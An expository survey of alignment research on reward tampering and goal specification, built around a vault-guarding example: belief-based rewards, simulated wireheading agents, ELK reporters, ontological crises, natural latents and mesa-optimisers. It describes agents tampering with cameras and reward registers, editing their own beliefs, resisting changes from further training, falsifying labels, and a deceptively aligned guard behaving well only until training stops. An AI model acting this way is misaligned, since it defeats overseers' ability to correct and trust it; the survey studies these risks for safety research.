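One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. The reward function could then reward the agent only for taking one step up and one step right and then stopping, which collects the diamond without tampering. This shows that a tamper-proof reward function can exist, but this one isn't very useful, because a designer who knew the correct moves could program them directly.

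The other remedy develops Hibbard's proposal by giving the reward function the agent's beliefs as input. To keep the agent from gaining reward by changing how it forms beliefs, Everitt and Hutter have it evaluate future histories with its current predictive model. When it evaluates a plan to edit its memory, it applies that model to the predicted history, including the edit. If the reward is the probability that the diamond is there, the result is the same as under the present-model rule, by the law of total expectation.

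Other reward functions can give a different result, even if the agent updates its beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its belief is above 0.4. Guarding gets an average reward of 0.8, because the camera will sometimes show an empty shelf. Covering the lens keeps the belief at 0.5 and gets a reward of 1, so the agent will avoid finding out what happened. If the reward instead requires a belief above 0.9, covering the lens gets nothing and guarding still averages 0.8. Everitt and Hutter similarly observe that rewarding the agent only when it is clear that it has completed the task can encourage it to gather revealing evidence.

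Using the present model has its own drawback, since a later model may represent the same belief differently. One model might represent 90% confidence in a certain state as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor as (0.1, 0.9), in which case a fixed reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. As with the reward function, an agent that plans for changes to its model may want to prevent them, even when they come from further training, while an agent that plans as if the model will stay the same has no incentive to influence it.

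These results require the reward function to stay fixed and interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the predictive model to affect the world only through the agent's actions. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the agent has completed the task, because the model learns to predict observations, and tracking something they never reveal would not improve its predictions. In the grid example, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by adding a fifth fake, which removes all the fakes. The diamonds' real positions therefore help predict what the agent may see later, though they would not if the fakes were permanent and perfect.

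Everitt and Hutter derive these claims from causal influence diagrams, which show how an action can affect the reward through other variables. An agent has no incentive to influence a variable as a means to reward unless a path runs from its action through that variable to the reward. Even when such a path exists, the agent may not have this incentive. Everitt and Hutter leave building and testing practical learning algorithms based on these principles to later work.

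### Six places to interfere

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) list the places where an agent could intervene between the world and its reward. They begin with AIXI, a theoretical ideal reinforcement learner that has unlimited computing power and acts on its environment from outside. Real agents are part of their environment, or "embedded" in it, to use Demski and Garrabrant's term. Majha and colleagues study "partially embedded" agents, whose actions can affect some of their own components as well as the state of the world.

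| What the agent changes | How this might look in the vault | Simulated? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | It sets the reward register to the maximum | Yes |
| Reward function | It makes every state of the vault earn the maximum | Yes |
| Observation signal | It replaces the camera's output with a picture of a diamond | Yes |
| Observation function | It reprograms the camera to turn every scene into a diamond | Yes |
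| Belief | It sets its stored belief in the diamond to 1 | No |
| Belief-update function | It makes all evidence raise that belief to 1 | No |

An agent has a reason to interfere with a component only if its reward depends on that component. It therefore has a reason to fake its observations only if its reward depends on them, which Majha and colleagues expect to be the case in practice. Making the reward depend on the agent's beliefs instead can stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt, but it may give the robot a reason to change its beliefs.

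Majha and colleagues are unsure whether perfect Bayesian updating would remove this incentive, because a robot that updates perfectly might still edit its memory to contain the most rewarding belief. Correct updating prevents the robot from gaining by closing its eyes, but editing a memory bypasses updating. Their agent follows the future-belief rule, since it maximises the reward it will receive from the beliefs it will have. An agent that followed the present-model rule could have the same access to its memory and no reason to misuse it.

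Majha and colleagues tested the other four routes with *AIXIjs* (2017), John Aslanides's software for demonstrating reinforcement learning agents. It already included a grid with a tile that changes the agent's sensors so that every reward becomes about 10¹⁶, far more than the agent could earn without tampering. They added tiles for the reward function, the observation signal and the observation function. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20 squares, and the agent's intended task was to find a square that dispensed reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently chose to wirehead, while more limited ones sometimes missed the opportunity.

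The simulations confirm what the theory predicts for reward maximisers that have an easy shortcut nearby. Majha and colleagues did not simulate agents that judge plans by their current model of the world, so the results are not evidence about such agents.

Majha and colleagues formally define wireheading as any action that affects the agent's own components. This would include an agent improving its observation function to form more accurate beliefs, and they acknowledge that the definition may cover some desirable cases. Representation hacking is narrower because the change must make a goal look better fulfilled than it is.

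### Why each remedy worsens another risk

According to Herd and colleagues, designers could try to prevent motivation drift by giving the agent fixed goals and not letting value spread by association. But fixed goals make representation drift more dangerous, since the agent's concepts will keep changing as it learns.

People seem to have some protection against this because their values do spread. Herd and colleagues borrow the example of a Christian who loses his faith but still believes in helping the poor. He first valued helping the poor because of his religion, but came to value it for its own sake. An agent with a single fixed goal would have no other values to fall back on if its understanding of that goal changed.

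The AI researcher Richard Loosemore asked how an AI could be intelligent enough to exterminate humanity and still mistake smiley faces for human happiness. Herd and colleagues answer that an AI cannot use its full intelligence to interpret a goal if hand-coded goals control that intelligence.

Letting values spread has the opposite drawback. A simulation can resemble the real thing in nearly every respect, so value is likely to spread to it too. The flexibility that lets someone keep caring about the poor could also lead an agent to care about simulated bunnies.

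| Design | Risks it reduces | Risks it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals and full model-based evaluation | Motivation drift and both kinds of hacking | Representation drift, and slow decisions |
| Values that spread by association and fast evaluation | Representation drift | Motivation drift and both kinds of hacking |

Herd and colleagues present this as an intuitive analysis and do not claim certainty. They have not measured how large each effect would be, and much of their case for flexible values depends on an analogy with people. Their dilemma also does not rule out an agent like Dewey's, which learns what its goal is but may be able to influence the evidence it learns from.

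### Learning a goal without bending the evidence

Everitt and Hutter address this problem in their 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning. Their agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. Like the reinforcement learning agent, it uses B to predict states and rewards. It also has a second distribution, C(u), which gives the probability that u is the true utility function. The delusion function d again represents any change to the reward before it reaches the agent.

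The agent values an action by the utility it expects, according to what it will believe about the utility function after it sees the reward:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s), summed over states s, rewards r and utility functions u.

This formula alone does not solve the problem, because an agent that receives reward r in state s rules out every utility function that does not assign r to s. Its expected utility is then always r, so it behaves exactly like a reward maximiser.

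In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that gives −1 for losing and 1/3 to one that gives 1 for losing. Both give 0 for a neutral position. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. It will then conclude that losing is good, because only the second function assigns 1 to a loss. This plan has a value of 1, while staying in the neutral position has a value of 0, so the agent changes the evidence to favour a goal that is easier to satisfy.

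Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting which actions the agent may take. For every state s that an action might lead to, and every reward r, the action must satisfy

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

The left side is the probability of receiving the reward r, and the right side is the probability that the true utility function assigns r to that state. If the agent loses with the rigged sensor, it is certain to receive 1, but the probability that losing has a true utility of 1 is only 1/3, so the constraint forbids the action. Losing with an unrigged sensor satisfies the constraint, but its expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

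For the permitted actions, Everitt and Hutter prove that the formula reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over s and u.

The reward no longer appears in what the agent maximizes, so the agent cannot gain by controlling it. The proof uses the fact that seeing the reward does not, on average, change the agent's belief about the utility function. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk inside, although seeing the milk should. A self-deluding agent is like someone who decides to look while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

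The constraint is attractive in practice because designers only need to be able to query the agent's probabilities. They do not have to list every way of tampering or find the part of a neural network that represents a rigged sensor. In a toy experiment, Everitt and Hutter combined five situations with four sensor settings, one of which always reported the maximum reward of 3. The reward maximiser always chose that setting, while the constrained agent was usually limited to states with an accurate sensor.

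The result depends on several assumptions, including that B and C agree whenever the sensor is honest. If they don't, the constraint will forbid honest actions too. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating C from B in a few states where the designers know the sensor is honest. Two well-chosen states were enough in the experiment, which had ten possible utility functions and seven levels of reward. The minimum number of states is the number of utility functions divided by the number of reward levels, so a realistic set of human goals could require a great many states.

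The proof also assumes that the agent has at least one permitted action and does not delude itself by accident. The second assumption is needed because some delusions satisfy the constraint. If the two utility functions in the chess example were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would leave the probability of each reward unchanged. The constraint would allow the swap, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

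The proposed constraint comes from the paper on value reinforcement learning, and it protects the agent's beliefs about the true utility function, not its whole world model. Herd and colleagues instead attribute it to the separate paper on self-modification and describe it as a rule that no action should produce an expected change in the world model. Taken literally, their version might even forbid guarding the vault, since guarding changes what the agent expects to find there.

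A rule closer to their description could still be useful. An agent could refuse any action that scores differently on the future-belief and present-model rules. This would exclude the forgotten photograph, which scores 1 on one and 0.5 on the other. But Everitt and Hutter did not propose this rule or prove anything about it, and it would work only if the agent could predict the corruption using its present model. Their own constraint takes the agent's predictions about the world as given, so it would not help an agent that wrongly believed the diamond was safe.

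Value reinforcement learning also depends on which utility functions the agent considers. One of them might assign value to the reward the agent receives, even if that reward has been tampered with. That function fits every possible reward, so no reward can count against it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions might start with too little probability to matter, but they leave the question open. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* is more pessimistic about an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations. If people send the agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and nothing it observes can prove otherwise.

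## How can a goal refer to a thing and not to the evidence for it?

An agent that learns its goal from rewards may conclude that people wanted the reward itself. Any goal a system learns from examples is ambiguous in the same way, because each example contains both the thing the designer cares about and evidence of it.

Suppose the agent in the vault has an internal variable that it acts to keep high. If its goal is about the diamond, the variable should be high when the diamond is there and low when it isn't. But when the diamond is there, the camera also shows a bright stone, and in the morning the owner writes "safe" in the log she uses to train the agent. The variable could stand for the diamond, the camera image, or the log entry.

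| Night | Diamond in the vault | Diamond on camera | "Safe" in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens with a photograph, and the owner finds out | No | Yes | No |
| Nobody comes, and the owner forgets to fill in the log | Yes | Yes | No |

If the training data contains only quiet nights and plain thefts, all three columns match and the agent could learn any of them. Adding nights with a photograph rules out the camera column, because the picture shows a diamond but those nights are not logged as "safe". The diamond and log columns differ only on the night with the forgotten entry, and the agent cannot learn from that night because it has no label.

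### Teaching a system what a bridge is

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* examines this problem in three ways of teaching an agent to build bridges. The simplest is to train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on the agent's observations. As before, the agent can satisfy the classifier by playing itself a video of bridge-building.

Another method gives the classifier the state of a world model instead. The system first learns the model purely by predicting what will happen. The classifier then learns from human-labelled examples which states of the model count as successful bridge-building. If the agent considers projecting a hologram over the river, its model will predict a river with no bridge, so the classifier should reject the plan even if no training example involved a hologram. One commenter on the post points out that camera data is also part of the physical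 world, so this classifier could still learn to look for a pattern in the camera. Examples with a television in front of the lens would correct that mistake.

Labelled examples would not correct one kind of error. Because people labelled the examples, a good model of the world will include the labelling. The classifier can therefore learn that "a bridge" means one of the situations recorded in its training data that people labelled as a bridge. Demski means this literally, so the hypothesis is about those recorded situations and not about what people would say if they saw a new bridge.

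The labelling hypothesis fits the data at least as well as the intended one. If the labellers never make a mistake, both fit perfectly, and more data of the same kind will not change the odds between them. If the labellers do make mistakes, the labelling hypothesis fits better. Suppose they label 1,000 examples and get 3 wrong. The labelling hypothesis gives the full set of labels a probability of 1. The bridge hypothesis, even if it allows for exactly the right error rate, gives them a probability of

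0.997⁹⁹⁷ × 0.003³,

or about 1 in 740 million. The bridge hypothesis can still win if the system considered it far more probable to begin with, perhaps because it is simpler, but the labels themselves count against it.

Negative examples cannot fix this. To show the system that the label is not what matters, the designers would need a situation labelled both as a bridge and as not a bridge. The commenter who raised the point about camera data also wonders whether this is ordinary overfitting, as when a system that has only seen pianos in green rooms learns that playing the piano requires a green room. But the designers can correct that error by showing the system a piano being played in a blue room, and they cannot train it on an example that has no label.

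An agent with this goal would gain little from a new bridge over a new river unless the bridge entered its training data with the right label. It might find it easier to falsify the data than to build the bridge.

In Demski's remaining method, people judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. In one version, they classify made-up cases, such as a bridge in an imaginary world where nobody labels anything. If "bridge" means "labelled as a bridge", the imaginary bridge is not a bridge. People will say that it is, which is evidence against the labelling hypothesis.

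This rules out the hypothesis only if it refers to labels inside the imaginary world. But the answers people give in the real world are also labels. A system could adopt the hypothesis that a bridge is whatever its trainers call a bridge, including in stories, and would then predict their answers perfectly. To rule this out, people would have to see the hypothesis itself and reject it. Demski acknowledges that the system would need to explain its learned models in terms that people understand, which is another unsolved problem.

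### Values that depend on things nobody observes

So far we have assumed that the designer knows what she means by a bridge. But her concepts are part of her own model of the world, and that model may be wrong.

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values are functions of latent variables in people's world models. Someone might pay an engraver to put her name on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. She wants her name to be there, not just to believe that it is, even though she will never find out. In Wentworth's simplified picture, she chooses the action a that maximises

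E[u(X) | a],

where X contains the variables in her model and the expectation uses her own beliefs. She does not have to calculate u for the whole world. If it is a sum of terms f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) + ..., and her action affects only X₃, she can compare the possible values of f₃ and ignore the rest. This is how someone can value the happiness of strangers whom she will never think about.

An agent's values are also hard to infer from her behaviour. Her choices reveal little about how much she values people she cannot affect. They also depend on her estimates, so they may not show whether she values a thing or her estimate of it. By the law of total expectation, someone who wants a diamond to be safe and someone who wants to be confident that it is safe will make the same choices, as long as both update their beliefs correctly and neither tampers with them.

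Wentworth's hardest case is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Merely convincing her that the ghosts are happy would not give her what she wants. But if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to the variable in her model that stands for their happiness. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables that someone values, and what "correspond" means.

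An AI that wants to help a person will repeat her mistakes if it plans with her model of the world. But if it plans with its own, better model, some inputs to her utility function may not exist.

Asking a person what she prefers does not avoid the dilemma. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but the pictures reveal it only when news reports cover it. She ranks the worlds with such reports low, and the AI learns that she wants genocides to stay out of the news. It could instead ask her to rank its possible actions, but then she would have to predict what each action would do. Some actions might not fit into her model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern person's.

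### Helping someone whose concepts you do not share

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) separates this mismatch between models from several problems that often accompany it: people cannot evaluate complicated outcomes well, many different utility functions fit the same behaviour, and an AI that is unsure about people's values may have an incentive to change them. Solving all of these would still leave the AI with values written in terms that are not in its own model.

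People talk about depression, for example, as a single hidden condition that causes poor sleep, low mood and other symptoms. But many psychologists think of it as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI understands all the links between the symptoms and has no separate variable for depression. The people it is helping can only think of depression as one thing, and they ask the AI to get rid of it. The AI should not simply convince them that the depression is gone, but it would also waste its better understanding if it fell back on their cruder model.

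Wentworth treats this as a problem of translation between two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case he would want the AI to recognise the failure instead of using the best translation available. He suggests starting from people's own beliefs about what is accurate. They might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed they are better than they can, even if they don't understand her theory. In the same way, an AI could plan with models that, by people's own standards, track the things they care about. They should believe that its estimate of depression correlates with how depressed they actually are. If it only had to correlate with their own estimate, the AI could succeed by fooling them.

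This shifts some of the difficulty onto the people, who need good reasons to trust the AI. Their standards for what counts as a better model may also be mistaken, and they may have none for cases they have never imagined.

A commenter on Demski's post objects that only a few of a person's values depend on ghosts, so someone who stops believing in them will still protect her family. Demski had imagined a harder case, in which people justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives by the happiness of their ancestors' ghosts. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep all, some or none of these values, and they might not trust their first reaction. The commenter is probably right that most people would cope, but the objection is weaker when the concept at risk is "person" or "happiness", since far more depends on those.

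Another commenter doubts that people have precise values for an AI to find. If they don't, calling the AI's version an approximation is misleading, because there is no exact original. This seems right, and it changes the task from finding a hidden function to choosing a reasonable interpretation of people's values. That interpretation would still need to refer to something in the AI's model.

Language models usually understand what people mean, which is evidence that an AI trained on human writing will have something close to many human concepts. But someone still has to connect the agent's goal to the right concept, because a system can understand a request without acting on it. The vault's agent might know exactly what its owner means by "safe" and still work only to get the word into her log.

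### Asking a model what is in the vault

If an AI's model already contains the facts people care about, people could try asking the AI about them. ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to train a system to answer such questions honestly.

Their version of the vault has a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to good ones. Some of those actions may be too complicated for people to follow and may work by tampering with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly. The designers therefore add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?".

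People can train the reporter only on situations they understand, because they need to know the right answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which of these descriptions they fit. The "human simulator" ignores the coordinates and works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would conclude.

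| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber visibly takes the diamond | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contains no cases of undetectable tampering, because people could not label them correctly. The human simulator and the translator therefore get the same score in training and differ only in those cases. This is the labelling problem again, because the human simulator predicts what the labeller would say. If the labellers make any mistakes in training, the simulator will copy them and score better than the translator.

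Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that translating is the most natural way for a reporter to answer, and they do not claim that training usually produces the simulator. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they work as both a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who looks for a conceivable situation in which it would fail. They considered richer training data and several ways of favouring honest reporters, and found counterexamples to all of them.

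The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another attempt, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more among situations that produce the same video. The human simulator will give the same answers for all of these situations, while the direct translator's answers will depend on what actually happened. But a dishonest reporter can vary its answers too, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. If a viewer would think there was a 95% chance that the diamond was there, the reporter could say "yes" in a random 95% of cases, regardless of where the diamond is. Its answers would then vary without telling the viewer anything new.

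The direct translator also works only if human concepts correspond to something in the predictor's model. Christiano and colleagues expect each concept to be some function of the variables in that model, as with the diamond's coordinates, but whether such a function exists depends on both the predictor's model and the human's.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

A single agent faces the same question when it replaces its own model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses "ontology" for the states and entities that an agent's model contains. If the agent adopts a new ontology, the goal it stated in the old one may no longer be well defined, and the agent cannot plan until it resolves this "ontological crisis". The crisis differs from representation drift, in which the agent's concepts change without the agent noticing.

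de Blanc proposes to look for a mapping φ from the new states to the old ones. The new utility function is then

U′(x) = U(φ(x)),

so each new state is as valuable as its old counterpart. To find the mapping, the agent compares what its actions do in each model. A new state should correspond to an old one if the two respond to the agent's actions in the same way.

Suppose the diamond sits on a trolley that runs along a rail, with the vault's door at the left end and a shelf at the right. The agent's old model has only two positions, "door" and "shelf", with utilities of 0 and 1. In that model, a push to the right always takes the trolley to the shelf, and a push to the left always takes it to the door. The agent then discovers that there is also a stop in the middle and that each push moves the trolley only one stop.

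Every push that finishes at the left-hand stop is a push to the left, so that stop should count as "door". Likewise, the right-hand stop should count as "shelf". But the trolley can reach the middle stop by a push to the right from the left-hand stop or a push to the left from the right-hand stop. The old model predicts "shelf" in the first case and "door" in the second, so no mapping fits perfectly. The best compromise is to treat the middle stop as "shelf" with probability 0.5.

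| New position | Chance that it counts as "shelf" | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand stop | 0 | 0 |
| Middle stop | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right-hand stop | 1 | 1 |

This lets the agent plan again, and the result looks sensible, but the value of 0.5 comes from the way the trolley moves, not from anything the owner said. She may consider the diamond perfectly safe at the middle stop if there is a locked gate between that stop and the door, but not safe at all if the gate is on the other side of the stop.

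The method fails more seriously if the agent also discovers that the trolley can be empty. Its old model had no such state, because the diamond had always been on the trolley. An empty trolley responds to pushes just as a full one does, so a mapping based on the effects of pushes will match an empty trolley at the right-hand stop with "shelf" and give it a utility of 1. Because the old model did not distinguish the diamond from the trolley, the mapping cannot be used to determine which of them the owner cared about.

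Demski's approach was to keep the original training examples and retrain the classifier whenever the model changes. This would help if some of the examples included an empty trolley, but it would bring back the labelling hypothesis. A later review of Wentworth's post suggests giving the agent a loosely specified ontology that never changes and defining its utility there. Each detailed model the agent considers must come with its own mapping to the fixed ontology, and the agent never faces a crisis because it rejects any model without one. But two models might predict the same observations and use different mappings, and the review leaves open what the agent could then learn about its goal.

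### Concepts that any good model must contain

A search for the best mapping will always find something, even if no good mapping exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains its concept. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variables have to account for everything that connects the two parts. If Λ stands for those variables, this means that

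P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Alice's latent variable is "natural" if it also satisfies a condition called redundancy, which means that she could work out its value from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature is a good example. If a container of gas has settled to an even temperature, one can measure that temperature in any reasonably large region of the gas, so temperature satisfies redundancy. Once one knows the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no information about their motion in a distant one, so temperature also satisfies mediation.

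Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent variables, whatever those are. The information in Alice's variable appears in both parts of the world. Bob's variables account for everything the two parts share, so they must contain that information too.

They also prove that no other kind of variable comes with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since knowing X₁ trivially accounts for its connection with X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so the redundancy condition requires her variable to be a function of X₂ as well.

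If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The two batches usually have the same median, so the median nearly satisfies redundancy. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

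The guarantee weakens quickly as the evidence becomes less reliable. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be in the vault or gone, and two instruments with independent errors report on it. If each is right 99% of the time, one reading leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. The theorem allows up to twice as much uncertainty given Bob's variables, about 0.16 bits. If the instruments are right only 90% of the time, the limit rises to 0.94 bits, so Bob's model might contain almost no information about the diamond.

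The choice of X₁ and X₂ matters even more. If they are two sets of sensor readings, a natural latent variable has to be a function of those readings, so it cannot distinguish a diamond from a fake that produces the same readings. The two agents would do better to choose two halves of the stone. Either half shows that the stone is made of diamond, and knowing the small flaws in one half barely helps predict those in the other. This makes "made of diamond" a roughly natural latent variable, but not "the owner's original diamond", because neither half shows whether the stone is the original or a perfect replica.

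Depression fails the same redundancy test across single symptoms, because poor sleep alone does not show that someone is depressed. It might do better if the symptoms were split into two large groups, since Wentworth and Lorell find that grouping many observations into two sets usually gives a stronger guarantee.

An earlier version of the theory used a looser definition, in which the observations did not have to determine the latent variable exactly. According to the introduction to *Natural Latents*, this gave a less satisfying guarantee of stability. Wentworth and Lorell have since proved that wherever a latent variable of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too.

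When applied to eliciting latent knowledge, the theorem gives conditions under which a direct translator must exist, but it does not show that training will find it instead of the human simulator, which also exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latent variables. The theorem also does not give either agent a reason to care about the variables they share.

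It is an empirical question how many human concepts are natural in this sense. Wentworth and Lorell argue that minds tend to converge on the same concepts, since babies can learn a word from a handful of examples and researchers find human-recognisable concepts inside neural networks. But most neural networks learn from text and photographs that people produced, which weakens the evidence from them. If they share human concepts because of that training data, as they may, a system that learned in some other way might not.

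### Concepts that better models may leave behind

People often want an AI to respect concepts that are much less precise than temperature. The vault's owner does not want her agent to talk her into caring only about a quiet night, so it must understand the difference between informing her and manipulating her. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that this difference has a precise definition useful for AI.

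Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, argues that people recognise manipulation by asking whose free will an action came from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action back to Bob. This way of thinking treats a person's will as a starting point with no causes. But what people want depends on their hormones, their circumstances and what others tell them. The better an AI can predict how these things affect someone, the less use it will have for the idea that her choices start with her. The AI may come to model her as one more system that responds predictably to the AI's actions. Its concept of manipulation could then disappear, or remain but have little influence on its plans.

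Byrnes considers several replacements. An AI could try to leave a person wanting what she would have wanted if it had done nothing, but then it could not tell her true facts that might change her mind. It could be indifferent to what she ends up believing, but Byrnes thinks a good teacher has to care whether the student understands. Another idea is to define an agent as something whose results are easier to predict than the steps it takes to reach them. This definition depends on the observer's limited knowledge, but so does temperature, which someone who could track every molecule would not need. However, the definition would still count a person as an agent if an AI had brainwashed her into wanting paperclips and she pursued them cleverly.

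A reply in the comments argues that a precise concept must exist. A general intelligence solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and the whole system would fail if the parts working on these kept overwriting one another's goals. A successful system must therefore have a way for its parts to cooperate without manipulating one another. Byrnes answers that human thought does not have separate parts of this kind. Someone working out how to dry a sweater keeps in mind that she wants to look nice in it, so she does not shrink it in a hot dryer.

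The reply includes the caveat that it gives a reason to expect a solution but not the solution itself. Even if such a rule existed, it might not apply to people. The parts of one system have a shared goal that determines when one part has harmed another, whereas a person may still be working out what she wants. Byrnes's conclusion is also tentative. He notes that people get by with inaccurate intuitions, such as the impression that the moon follows them as they walk. But someone who calculates lunar orbits puts that impression aside while working, and an AI might likewise put aside its intuitions about manipulation when it plans.

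### What selection shaped a representation to track

Teleosemantics, an approach that Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed in the 1980s, tries to explain how one thing can represent another by looking at the representation's history. On this view, a representation means whatever selection shaped it to track.

The standard example is a frog that catches flies. A signal in its brain makes it snap at any small, dark, moving object, including a pellet that someone flicks past it. Correlation alone cannot explain why snapping at a pellet is a mistake, because the signal correlates with pellets as well as flies. But frogs have this signal because it helped their ancestors to eat, and pellets did not feed them. The signal therefore means something like "food", and the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet. Critics reply that flies, food and small dark objects nearly always went together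 in the ponds where frogs evolved, so the history may not settle which of them the signal means. A common answer is that it means food, because food explains why the signal helped.

By the same test, the bridge classifier's variable seems to mean "labelled as a bridge" rather than "bridge", because the labels explain which changes training kept. Training keeps the changes that make the classifier's output match the labels, even when the labels are wrong. If someone had labelled a real bridge "not a bridge", training would have pushed the classifier away from the right answer, and a photograph labelled "bridge" would have pushed it towards the wrong one.

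A defender of teleosemantics could include more of the history. The labellers chose the labels by looking at bridges, and the designers would have scrapped a system whose bridges fell down. If these choices also count as selection, the variable may mean "bridge" after all. The theory has no clear rule for which selection process counts when one operates inside another.

Designers could try to make selection depend on the bridges themselves, without relying on a label. They might keep a system only if lorries can cross the bridges it builds. But someone has to check whether the lorries got across, and the designers will act on the result of that check. Evolution needs no such check, since a frog that eats only pellets will starve whether or not anyone records it.

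Showing that a system's representation refers to the thing itself would not make the system safe either. The frog's signal may mean "food", but the frog still swallows the pellet. By the same standard, a classifier's variable could mean "bridge", and an agent that relied on it might still accept a photograph of a bridge.

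## Does training produce agents that want reward or agents that want things in the world?

A system can have an accurate concept of a bridge without caring whether any bridges stand. What a trained agent cares about depends on how training has shaped its choices. The designers of that training choose only the reward, so nobody specifies the agent's goal directly.

Suppose the vault's owner trains a guard by reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 each morning that the camera shows a diamond. After thousands of nights, the guard is very good at its job. It might want reward, a bright picture on the camera, or a diamond in the vault, and it will behave the same way in each case as long as nobody tampers with anything. The reward maximisers in earlier sections wanted reward by definition, because they ranked plans by a formula that added up rewards. A trained network comes with no such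 formula, so anyone who expects it to want reward has to explain how training would produce that desire.

### The objective of training and the objective of the agent

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is good for from what it pursues. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a network that recognises images is usually not an optimiser, but the learning algorithm that produced it is, because it searches for settings that reduce the network's errors.

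A learning algorithm may produce a network that makes plans. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the algorithm that produces it the base optimiser. The algorithm selects networks according to the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected total reward. The network selects plans according to its mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making these two objectives match, and outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the designers want.

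Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent learns to find its way through mazes where every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door, but an agent that wants to reach red things will score just as well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, that agent will navigate skilfully to the red objects. They call such an agent "pseudo-aligned", because its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not everywhere else.

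In the vault, the base objective depends on the camera's picture, so outer alignment has failed before training begins. A guard with perfect inner alignment would share that objective and cover the lens. The owner would be much better off with a guard that had come to want the diamond itself, even though that guard would be pseudo-aligned.

An agent that pursues the base objective can hold it in different ways. It may have internalised the objective as part of its own goal. A guard with this kind of goal has a built-in idea of a good picture and keeps using it even if the owner later rewards something else. Alternatively, the agent's goal may point to the base objective through its world model. A capable agent will learn facts about its own training, including what earns reward, and its goal could be to achieve whatever objective those facts identify. If a guard with this second kind of goal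 learns that the owner now rewards something else, its behaviour changes but its goal stays the same.

With a pointer, the learning algorithm doesn't have to store the same knowledge twice, once in the world model and once in the goal. But a pointer is ambiguous in the same way as a concept learned from labels. "Whatever my training rewards" might refer to a safe diamond, a good picture or the number in the register, and these differ on the night of the photograph.

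An agent can also model the base objective and pursue it only as a means to another goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A guard that wanted to leave the building might protect the diamond until the owner stopped training it, so that training would not change its goal. This agent knows everything about the base objective that the others know, and it earns the same reward.

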